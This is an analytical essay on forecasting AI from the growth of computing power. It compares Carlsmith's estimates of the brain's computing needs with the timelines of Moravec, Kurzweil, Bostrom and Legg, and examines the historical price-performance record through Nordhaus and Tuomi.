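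Simulation takes much more computing than imitation, but people consider it because imitation requires someone to know what each part of the brain is for. Moravec could write a substitute for the retina because its job is fairly simple. According to Carlsmith, neuroscientists don't know what task most of the brain's circuits perform, especially outside the systems that handle the senses and movement. He cites an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of an old computer's microprocessor. They could observe and alter anything in it, and they found interesting patterns, but the methods didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

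Simulation needs less of that understanding, but it still requires accurate knowledge of the parts. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the living worm across a wide range of situations. A shortage of FLOP/s was probably not the reason, because the worm's nervous system is so small.

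### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task that a brain can. One of his examples is writing a competent review of a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* within a week. The question concerns only inputs and outputs, not consciousness.

He puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the signals that cells send to one another. An event inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that cell sends, so he reasons that a model can skip or summarise everything else. The calculation has four parts.

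The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spike a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second. In the simplest model, processing a spike at a synapse takes one FLOP, because the computer only has to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike for complications, so the range becomes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

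The model must also calculate when each of 100 billion neurons fires. The simple rule common in artificial neural networks, applied every hundredth of a second, requires about 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A neuron model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns, takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electrical currents behind a spike, take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith considers them more than is needed.

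Learning changes the strength of synapses, and neuroscientists don't agree on how. Carlsmith uses known learning methods as a guide. The usual method for training artificial networks, for example, roughly doubles the computing needed to run one. He settles on 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, but calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate.

**Everything else.** The brain also uses slower chemical signals, electric fields and cells other than neurons. Carlsmith expects these to add little.

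The total remains between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Moravec's 10¹⁴ falls within this range if an instruction counts as roughly one FLOP, and so does Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶.

Carlsmith's functional method generalises Moravec's. It starts with a part of the brain whose work a program can already do, then scales the program's computing up to the whole brain. He trusts this method less, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain, and partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex, another candidate, is doing. Still, he takes the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

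The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's power supply limits how many bits it can erase each second. Carlsmith quotes a calculation by Sandberg that divides the brain's 20 watts by 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules and gets about 1.6 × 10²² operations a second. By the standard formula, the minimum at body temperature is nearer to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which would lower the ceiling to about 7 × 10²¹. A FLOP consists of many simpler operations, so a ceiling in FLOP/s should be lower still. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, although several of his experts were quite confident in it.

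His fourth method starts from how fast the brain moves information around. He discusses it only briefly and hadn't checked its estimates.

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. These are personal judgements, and he says his way of finding experts probably favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

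### Dendrites, glia and the burden of proof

The most serious argument for a much higher number is that dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals, may combine those signals in complicated ways. A single neuron could then compute as much as a small network. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of one neuron and its dendrites. Carlsmith estimates that their network needs about 10 million FLOPs for each millisecond of activity. At that rate, 100 billion neurons would need 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times the top of his range.

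He doesn't raise the range, because he sees little other evidence that dendrites make so much difference. Beniaguev's network also shows only that this much computing is enough to copy the detailed model. A program that uses less computing might copy it too, and the brain may not depend on everything in the model.

Some experts Carlsmith consulted argued that a neuron's computation must be simple because so little information passes through it, perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second going in and about ten coming out. Carlsmith points out that getting from a small input to a small output can still take an enormous amount of calculation. For example, factoring one number used to test codebreaking methods took about 900 years of processor time, though the number is only about 800 bits long. A neuron's computation may still be simple, but the small amount of information passing through it isn't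 enough to show that.

Glia, the brain's other cells, are a weaker reason to raise the estimate. They are about as numerous as neurons, and biologists used to think they mostly kept neurons supplied and healthy. Carlsmith cites a 2019 study of zebrafish in which astrocytes, one type of glia, seemed to keep track of failed actions and trigger a change of behaviour. So glia probably do some computing. But many of their signals take seconds, and simulating slow signals takes little computing.

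Estimates depend about as much on how often synapses are updated as on the biology. Carlsmith counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updates every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second. This difference accounts for most of the gap between his range and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a spiking network, though both describe much the same biology.

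Carlsmith noticed that the experts he consulted started from different defaults. Some began with a simple model that had worked reasonably well and wanted a reason to add detail, while others began with the full complexity of the cell and wanted a reason to leave anything out. With so little decisive evidence, people tend to end up near where they started. A forecaster only has to judge which side is more likely to be right, not prove it, and Carlsmith argues that being unable to rule out a high number is a poor reason to expect one.

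### Memory and communication

A machine with enough FLOP/s could still fall short of a brain, because it also has to store information and move it around. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, and warns that his figures therefore don't show which actual computers would match a brain. Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses in his large brain simulation. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Moravec's allowance of one byte per synapse comes to 100 terabytes, a hundredth of what Izhikevich needed.

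AI Impacts tried to measure the brain's internal communication instead. It used TEPS (traversed edges per second), the number of links in a network that a machine can follow each second. It estimated that the brain performs between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. If brains have the same ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS as computers, that corresponds to about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the ratio came from a small number of computers, and AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have a similar one.

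The brain may well not have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a computer, since it could be much better at communication. In that case, converting its TEPS (traversed edges per second, a measure of communication) into FLOP/s overstates how much calculation it does. Even so, a computer could match the brain in calculation and still fall short in communication. At the ratio AI Impacts found, a computer with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would manage about 1.7 × 10¹² TEPS, roughly a tenth of the lowest figure for the brain.

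### Does the brain have a figure at all?

One objection is that brains don't perform operations the way computers do. They have no central clock, they are noisy, and many of their signals vary continuously. This would matter if Carlsmith were trying to count the brain's FLOPs, but he needs to assume only that a sufficiently powerful computer could perform the same tasks by some means. He notes that most scientists accept this assumption, though some philosophers and physicists dispute it.

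Moravec defended this assumption by arguing that the mind arises from physical law, which computers can simulate. He said that if he was wrong, researchers would eventually find particular human or animal skills that robots could not acquire even with enough computing power to match the whole brain. He saw no sign of this yet.

A better objection is that "the computing power of the brain" has no single meaning. Carlsmith largely agrees, and compares the brain to a steel bridge. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks the bridge is equal to, but someone who wants to build a brick bridge across the same river can study the steel one and conclude that 100,000 bricks would be enough. The builder doesn't need to know the smallest number that would work, which might be far lower.

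This is a good reply in defense of the weak conclusion, that hardware stops being the limit after some date, because that conclusion requires only an amount of computing that would be enough, not the brain's true equivalent. It does not help the strong conclusion, because that amount is enough only for someone who already has the right program. Producing the program by training is a separate computation, and a much larger one.

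The reply also depends on having a real upper bound. Moravec's 100 million MIPS is a guess at what efficient programs would need, not an upper bound, and it would be too low if the rest of the brain does more complicated work than the retina. Carlsmith's 10²¹ FLOP/s is closer to an upper bound, but it is a million times his 10¹⁵, so a forecaster who wants to be 90 percent sure of having enough hardware must wait twenty doublings longer than one who is satisfied with slightly better than even odds.

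## What dates did the extrapolation give, and did the hardware arrive on time?

Moravec, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, all published dates based at least partly on the growth of computing power. Most gave one date for hardware as powerful as a brain and another for AI as capable as a person. People who quote these forecasts often confuse the two dates and tend to leave out the price of the machine, which matters because a supercomputer should match the brain decades before a home computer does.

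### Moravec's moving date

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) looked back on thirty years of his own forecasts. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performs about a trillion operations a second, and thought an Apollo-scale project could build a machine that fast in about ten years for a few billion dollars. In his 1976 essay he expected a million dollars to be enough. By the end of the 1970s it was clear that nobody would pay for such a project. He then thought a supercomputer could have the necessary power in about 20 years, if people put as much effort into it as the weapons laboratories put into theirs. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he turned to the price of ordinary computers.

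Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* estimated that matching the human brain would take 10 trillion operations a second. If prices kept falling as they had, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In 2004 Moravec recalled the forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The two versions agree, because a fall from $10 million to $1,000 in twenty years means that the price halves every 18 months, which puts the $10,000 machine at about 2025.

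In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a supercomputer with enough power for human-level AI before 2010, but only if the trend continued. Some critics have since wrongly claimed that the book predicted human-level AI itself by then. Moravec discussed human equivalence under the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years," which points to 2028. He also described the robot of half a century later, which would reason far better than people and see and move about as well as they do. That puts human-level AI between 2028 and 2038. Readers still disagree about 2028, because the 40 years may refer only to the power of a personal computer.

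His next forecast fits this reading. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected computers to become a thousand times more powerful within a decade, which should make robots with the senses and motor skills of a reptile possible. Since he hoped for reptile-level robots in 2001, he was probably not expecting human-level ones in 2010. Even the reptile forecast was optimistic. In 2004 Moravec rated the onboard computers of the self-navigating vehicles the company Seegrid was building at about a billion operations a second, which by his numbers is the brainpower of a guppy.

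The critics would have a better case against Hans Moravec's essays of 1976 and 1978, in which he did say that human equivalence could be reached in the 1980s.

By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, but he still expected home computers to reach it before 2030. The date stayed the same because his newer price data showed computing getting cheaper faster than before, which offset the higher estimate. Its stability is therefore not evidence that the method was reliable.

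Moravec later became more cautious. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, quotes him as saying in 2009 that home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS and would need another 20 or 30 years to close the gap. Closing the remaining 10,000-fold gap would take 13.3 doublings, so his forecast implies a doubling time of 18 to 27 months, whereas in 1998 he had seen computers double every year. He still expected robots to surpass human intelligence well before 2050.

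### Kurzweil's formula

In 2001 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the power of one human brain, by his estimate 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, around 2023. Elsewhere in the same essay he gave 2010 for supercomputers and around 2020 for personal computers. He also published the formula that he had fitted to the machines of the twentieth century:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

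For the year 2000, the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11, or 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The extrapolation passes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second late in 2023. It is optimistic mostly because it puts one exponential inside another, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, from about fourteen and a half months in 2000 to eleven months in 2023.

One of Kurzweil's assumptions makes his date hard to test. He said his figures after 2000 were for calculations that imitate connections between neurons, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary processor's calculations. He estimated that this difference made his date about six years earlier. A test using ordinary calculations might therefore have to wait until 2029.

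Kurzweil has kept to one year, 2029, in his forecasts for AI. In an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he said his forecast that computers will pass the Turing test in 2029 dates from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. A computer passes this test if people who talk with it can't tell that it isn't human. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter about Kurzweil, quotes a broader version, in which AI can "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. A program might fool people in conversation and still fail at many other things people do, so the Turing test forecast could prove right and the broader one wrong. The chapter also gives his date for the singularity, 2045, by which time he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with their machines.

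### Bostrom's two brains

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) extrapolated from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁴ operations a second, between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether speed doubled every 12 or every 18 months. Simulating every neuron separately would take about 10¹⁷, which he expected between 2015 and 2024. He added that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to such a machine.

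His AI forecast was for superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He made a case for expecting it within the first third of the century, by about 2033.

Bostrom thought Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012, after which forecasters should look directly at what is physically feasible and accept more uncertainty. But he still used it to calculate the dates for the higher estimate, both of which fall after 2012. His later paper *When Machines Outsmart Humans* has supercomputers reaching the upper estimate before 2019, with doublings every two years. That is earlier than 2024 despite a slower rate, so he must have used a faster starting machine or a lower estimate for the brain.

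### Is Legg's 2028 a hardware forecast?

Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his annual review of predictions, named 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI. The average of his probability distribution was 2028, and he was 90 percent sure the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. He opened the post with a graph of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years. But he concluded from it that computing power was unlikely to limit AI any longer, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He based the rest of his argument on neuroscience and machine learning.

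Legg's later account ties the date more closely to the curve. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had formed his view around 2001 after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book. The book convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. He expected this to make algorithms that could use them increasingly valuable, and thought somebody would probably find them. He also worked out that in the 2020s it should be possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

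Legg's forecast is similar to Moravec's, but its threshold was the amount of data in a human lifetime rather than affordable computing power equal to the brain's. His 2009 post doesn't mention this argument, and he wrote in it that he had already held his prediction for ten years, which would date it to slightly before 2001. His recollection may have simplified events a little.

Carl Shulman objected in the comments on the post that other people with similar knowledge made very different predictions, so Legg needed a good explanation for being 90 percent sure of such a narrow window. Legg answered that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AI design and computing trends together, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him. He admitted that this was quite likely a biased sample, and I don't think his reply justifies 90 percent confidence.

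By 2023 Shane Legg was giving a 50 percent chance of AI that does "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gave the same odds in a later interview. Legg now calls this level minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence). He expects AI that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years after it.

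| Forecast | Brain estimate, operations per second | Supercomputer | $1,000 computer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | before 2010, for $10 million | by 2030 | about 2028 to 2038 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | by about 2008 | before 2030 | by about 2050 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 2004 to 2024 | none | superintelligence by about 2033 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | by 2010 | around 2020 or 2023 | 2029 |
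| Legg, 2009 | none | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020 | none | most likely 2025, average 2028 |

### How far the inputs move the date

Moravec wrote that individual AI programs had 500 MIPS available by 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. Programs would have that much computing power in about 2016 if it doubled every 12 months, 2024 if every 18 months, and 2033 if every 24 months.

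500 MIPS is too high a starting point for a $1,000 computer. Moravec recalled in 2004 that AI researchers in the mid-1990s got 100 MIPS from expensive workstations. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) lists personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and a little over 100 in 1997. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* says PCs were still a million times less powerful than the brain in 1999, which also implies about 100 MIPS.

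The table below starts from 100 MIPS in 1997 and varies the brain estimate. It counts one instruction as one operation.

| Brain estimate, operations per second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2020 | 2032 | 2044 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2027 | 2042 | 2057 |
| 10²¹ | 2040 | 2062 | 2083 |

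A tenfold higher brain estimate adds 3.3 years in the first column and 5 in the second, which matches Bostrom's figure of three to five. With Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, lengthening the doubling time from 12 months to 24 delays the date by twenty years. At the 12-month rate, the brain estimate would have to be a million times higher to cause the same delay. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ gives dates from 2014 to 2057.

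Grace also questioned the $1,000 budget. A $1,000 computer that does useful work for 40 hours a week over a few years costs about $0.16 an hour, while the person it replaces may earn several hundred times as much. She thought someone would build human-level AI, at the latest, when the hardware cost $1 million. A machine that lasts three years and does the work of a $50-an-hour employee should be worth about that much. Making the budget a thousand times larger moves the predicted date a bit over a decade earlier.

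Grace calculated that, at 2015 prices, enough hardware to match Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power cost about $3 an hour, and that it had probably become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. If Moravec was right about the brain and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It hadn't, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong. Higher estimates for the brain remained possible, and Grace got dates between 2027 and 2055 for the three levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered most plausible.

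### The supercomputers

Moravec's 1988 forecast for supercomputers came true six years early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, well below the cost he had predicted, and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second.

The hardware also arrived within Bostrom's date ranges, though these were wide. On the standard test for supercomputers, which times them on a large system of linear equations, IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2005 and its Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. Kurzweil expected 2 × 10¹⁶ by 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 reached it in 2013. Legg expected 10¹⁸ by 2020, and the American machine Frontier reached it in 2022.

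None of these machines became intelligent when it reached an estimated threshold of computing power, but nobody on this list had said it would. Moravec expected supercomputers to go on running physics problems, and roboticists couldn't get time on the Virginia Tech machine.

### What $1,000 buys now

The cheapest arithmetic for a home computer comes from its graphics card. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5080 in January 2025 at a list price of $999. Its 10,752 arithmetic units can each do two operations on 32-bit numbers per clock tick, and the clock runs at about 2.6 billion ticks a second, which gives 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in all. The card also has circuits for the multiplications that AI programs rely on, and these run faster on shorter, less precise numbers.

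| Number format | Peak operations per second | Share of 10¹⁴ | Share of 10¹⁵ | Share of 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 56% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 16-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 110% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 8-bit | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 230% | 23% | 2.3% |
| 4-bit | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 900% | 90% | 9% |

These are peak rates, and real programs run slower. The price is the launch price of the card alone, and shops may charge more in 2026. But $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 today, which should pay for most of the rest of the computer. An error of a factor of two would shift the date by only one doubling time.

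On speed, Moravec's forecast came true before his 2030 deadline. The card can reach his 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits, and 8 bits may be the fairer comparison, because he assumed that each synapse stores about one byte. By a conversion that Grace took from Sandberg and Bostrom, 100 million MIPS corresponds to only about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which the card exceeds even at 32 bits. Moravec had general-purpose computers in mind, and a graphics card is fast only when it does the same thing to many numbers at once. But he based his estimate on detecting edges all over an image, which is that kind of work.

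Kurzweil's forecast failed. The card falls short of 2 × 10¹⁶ by a factor of 22 at 4 bits and about 360 at 32 bits. His formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, which puts the card below his curve by a factor of 55 to 900. The hundredfold saving he expected from specialised calculations doesn't narrow the gap much, because 4-bit arithmetic on dedicated circuits is already a saving of that kind.

Memory is much further behind. The card has 16 gigabytes, about a six-thousandth of Moravec's figure for the brain, which leaves a gap of between twelve and thirteen doublings. His ratio was one byte for every operation per second, but at 16-bit precision the card has one byte for every 7,000. He allowed for exceptions such as video processors, which have many MIPS per megabyte and from which graphics cards descend. For a $1,000 machine, memory turned out to be the bottleneck, a possibility Bostrom had considered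 before deciding that forecasters could safely concentrate on speed.

### Scoring the AI dates

As of October 2026, the main dates predicted for AI are still in the future. Legg's most likely year for human-level AI, 2025, has passed, but he never gave it as a deadline. In 2011 he described his prediction as a log-normal distribution with a peak at 2025 and an average of 2028, which implies that he thought human-level AI was about as likely to arrive after 2027 as before it.

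Even when the predicted dates arrive, people will probably disagree about whether the predictions came true, as they already disagree about whether today's strongest systems are human-level. Legg proposed a test to Patel in which a system must first match people on a very broad set of mental tasks, and critics then search for an ordinary task that people can do and the system can't. If they try hard and find none, the system counts as human-level. This is stricter than a Turing test and probably fairer than letting forecasters judge their own predictions. Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent in 2010, but *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that some independent estimates were much lower.

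How the AI arrives will also matter. Companies train and run the strongest systems of 2026 in data centres, on hardware that costs far more than $1,000. If one of those systems meets Kurzweil's description in 2029, he will have got the year right but greatly underestimated the price of the hardware. Legg has a somewhat better claim, since he told Patel in 2023 that models could now train on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, the threshold Legg remembered waiting for.

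Moravec foresaw part of this arrangement in 1998. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that fits in a robot, to work through large sets of training examples and turn the results into programs that the manufacturer would copy into every robot. This is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody would dedicate a $20 million computer to developing one artificial person. If the result can be copied, the computer's owner gets as many artificial people as there are cheaper computers to run them, and has good reason to start long before the price falls to $1,000.

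## Does a law lie behind the long curve?

The argument's second premise is that price-performance will keep growing roughly as it has. A long record of growth is some evidence for this, but it would help to know what caused the growth and whether that cause still operates. Kurzweil proposed the law of accelerating returns to explain the whole curve, from the census tabulators of 1890 to the chips of 2000 and beyond. Computing certainly got cheaper very fast after 1945. It is much less clear that it did so before then, or that one law covers both periods.

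### Two feedback loops

According to Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, technologies improve exponentially and the rate of improvement also rises. Kurzweil applied the law to technology in general, and expected the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. For computing, he described two feedback loops. Engineers use computers to design better computers. And as computers do more for the money, people spend more on them, which pays for more research and factories.

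Kurzweil also put the loops into equations. In simplified form, let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the speed that a fixed sum of money buys. Suppose that V is proportional to W, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to V. Then knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself:

dW/dt = c × W

This is ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. The second loop makes c grow as well. If the resources that go into computing rise exponentially, so does c, and the doubling time keeps shrinking. The result is a double exponential, the kind of formula Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines.

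The weak point is the assumption that speed is proportional to knowledge. If engineers find the easy improvements first, a fourfold gain in knowledge might only double the speed. In that case, the first loop would make speed rise by the same amount each year. Tools would still help to build better tools, but each round would help less. A feedback loop can therefore produce very different rates of growth, and only the data can show which one computing followed.

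Kurzweil accepted that no single technology can improve forever. He expected each one to slow down as engineers used up its possibilities, increasing the pressure to find a replacement. By his count, computing had already gone through five technologies: electromechanical calculators such as those used in the 1890 census, relay-based machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. He expected a sixth to take over when flat chips reached their limits.

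Kurzweil read from his chart a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. If these figures are right, growth has been speeding up for nearly a century, across several unrelated kinds of machine. That would be fairly strong evidence that the cause is something deeper than any one technology.

### The break around the Second World War

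Nordhaus found a sudden change in the trend, whereas Kurzweil saw steady acceleration. Before 1945, the price of a computation fell by about 0.6 percent a year after inflation, so halving it would take more than a century. That estimate is so uncertain that the price may not have fallen at all. In the decade after 1945, it fell by about 45 percent a year. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the most likely date of the break at 1944, though it can't distinguish that year from nearby ones.

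The three authors disagree widely about the years before the break. In both 2002 and 2007, Nordhaus gave a tenfold gain in capability from clerk to mechanical calculator. The gain per dollar was only fivefold, with the price of a million computations falling to about $92 on the typical device of 1900 to 1939.

Moravec's data show a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time implies 13.3 doublings between 1910 and 1950, or about a ten-thousandfold gain. His period includes the first five years after the war, which would account for roughly a tenfold gain at Nordhaus's post-war rate. Excluding those years reduces Kurzweil's figure to about a thousandfold, the same as Moravec's. This agreement means little, since Kurzweil drew on Moravec's data.

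Some of the gap between a factor of ten and a factor of a thousand probably comes from the choice of machines. Konrad Zuse's relay computers, two of which Nordhaus couldn't verify, appear at the end of the pre-war period, so they strongly affect how steep pre-war growth looks. Nordhaus also used the median device in each period, and a chart of the best machines would rise faster. But he estimates that even the best pre-war machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk. His pre-war figures are crude, but they deserve more trust than the other two sets because he checked the original sources.

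Growth after the war was rapid but didn't speed up steadily. The table below gives the logarithmic rates from Nordhaus's regression and the halving times that follow from them.

| Period | Fall in the price of computation, per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 23 months |
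| 1975–1985 | 22% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months |

Progress slowed for three decades, then became faster than ever. Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of about 18 months for 1980, less than half the figure Nordhaus found for the surrounding decade. Nordhaus couldn't establish why the slowdown happened or exactly when it began.

The timing is also a problem for the idea that computing advances by jumping from one technology to the next. Stored programs, relays and vacuum tubes all entered computing around the Second World War, which fits the 1944 break well. But the second acceleration, in the mid-1980s, came in the middle of Kurzweil's fifth technology. As Nordhaus points out, the gains in the three decades before 2006 came from improving one basic design, a stored-program computer built around microprocessors descended from a 1971 Intel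 chip.

The break matters for forecasting because it reduces how much of the curve counts as evidence. In 1997 Moravec saw a millionfold gap, or twenty doublings, between a personal computer and the brain. At Nordhaus's average rate for 1850 to 2006, a doubling every 3.7 years, closing that gap would take 74 years. At the rate of the first post-war decade, it would take about 31. The average describes neither the years before 1945 nor those after, and without it the earlier years contribute almost nothing to the forecast, which leaves a record of rapid growth about sixty years long instead of a century and a half.

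Someone who extended Nordhaus's pre-war trend in 1939 would have expected the cost of computing to stay about the same, and would have missed the steep fall that followed. The trend could change that abruptly again, in either direction. On Kurzweil's reading, there was no abrupt change, and forecasters should expect doubling times to keep shrinking.

### Tuomi's attack and Kurzweil's defence

The Finnish innovation researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that even Moore's law, which covers the best-documented part of the curve, had never accurately described the chip industry. He argued that it had survived largely because people kept changing what it meant.

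Moore's claim of 1965 was about the chips with the lowest manufacturing cost per component. He expected the number of components on them to double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he counted the most complex chips instead, and lowered the rate to a doubling every two years. Later writers turned the law into a claim about chip speed, then about computing power in general, then about its price. Each version adds an assumption, because a chip with twice as many components isn't necessarily twice as fast, and a computer that contains it doesn't necessarily cost half as much per calculation. Many writers also credited Moore with a doubling time of 18 months, a figure he denied giving. He said it came from a colleague at Intel, who had combined the two-year rule with increases in clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second.

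Moore's law was flexible, and so was the evidence for it. In 1975, Moore presented a memory chip with 16,384 bits to show that his forecast was on track. According to Tuomi, he plotted it at about 32,000 components and then did his calculations as if it had 64,000. Intel sold the chip for only a few months.

Chart makers can also choose which date to give a chip. Memory chips with 16 kilobits went on sale in 1976, but 1983 might be a better date based on the number shipped. With seven years to choose from, a chart maker can easily make an irregular series look straight.

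Tuomi also counted the transistors on Intel's microprocessors. The number doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 appeared in the mid-1980s, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Pessimist*, took Tuomi's figures to suggest a doubling time closer to three years, and noted how much this would matter for long-range predictions like Kurzweil's. At three years per doubling, Moravec's gap of twenty doublings would take sixty years to close.

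This is a good case against treating Moore's law as precise, but Tuomi goes too far when he claims that it was never valid. His own figures run from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or an average of one every two years, which is almost exactly the rate Moore gave in 1975, though the growth was irregular. Tuomi's partial answer is that much of the late growth came from putting memory on the same chip as the processor. One Celeron processor of 1998 had 7.5 million transistors. The version that followed a couple of months later had 19 million, mostly because it included extra memory, but it wasn't twice as powerful.

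In 2003 Tuomi extended his criticism to Kurzweil's chart. Among other things, he disputed the placement of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine at 1900, since Babbage designed it in the 1830s and nobody ever built one. He also questioned the price given for the IBM 7090, a large transistor computer of 1959. In a published reply, Kurzweil stood by the overall trend.

Even a tenfold error in the IBM price would hardly matter. It would move one point by 3.3 doublings on a curve that rises through dozens, and the chart has plenty of other machines from around 1959. Babbage's engine is a more serious problem because it is at the start of the chart, with few other machines near it. It never had a measured speed or a market price. Plotting it in the 1830s instead of at 1900 would suggest that computing made much less progress in the nineteenth century.

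Tuomi's complaint about how Kurzweil selected his machines is similarly stronger for the years before 1945. Someone choosing which computers to plot can favour those near the line. Selection can't explain the growth after 1945, since Nordhaus used a much larger set of machines and found growth just as fast. Before 1945 there are so few machines that selection could account for much of the slope.

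Their most interesting disagreement is about economics. Tuomi argued that the chip industry had grown under unusual conditions. For decades it could sell almost anything it made, so technical progress depended on what manufacturers could supply and hardly at all on what customers wanted. The microprocessor also let manufacturers leave most of the cost of designing complicated systems to the people who wrote the software. Tuomi expected these conditions to disappear as chips became a larger part of the economy. An early sign came in the mid-1980s, when Intel had a leading memory chip ready but would have needed about $400 million for new facilities. Nobody was making money from memory at the time, so Intel left the business.

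Kurzweil's theory can account for part of this objection, because growing investment is one of his two feedback loops. He has also often claimed that the curve ran smoothly through the Great Depression and the world wars, which would mean that it doesn't depend on particular economic conditions. Nordhaus's figures are evidence against that claim. If prices barely fell before 1945, there was little progress for the Depression to interrupt, and the sharpest change in the record came during a world war.

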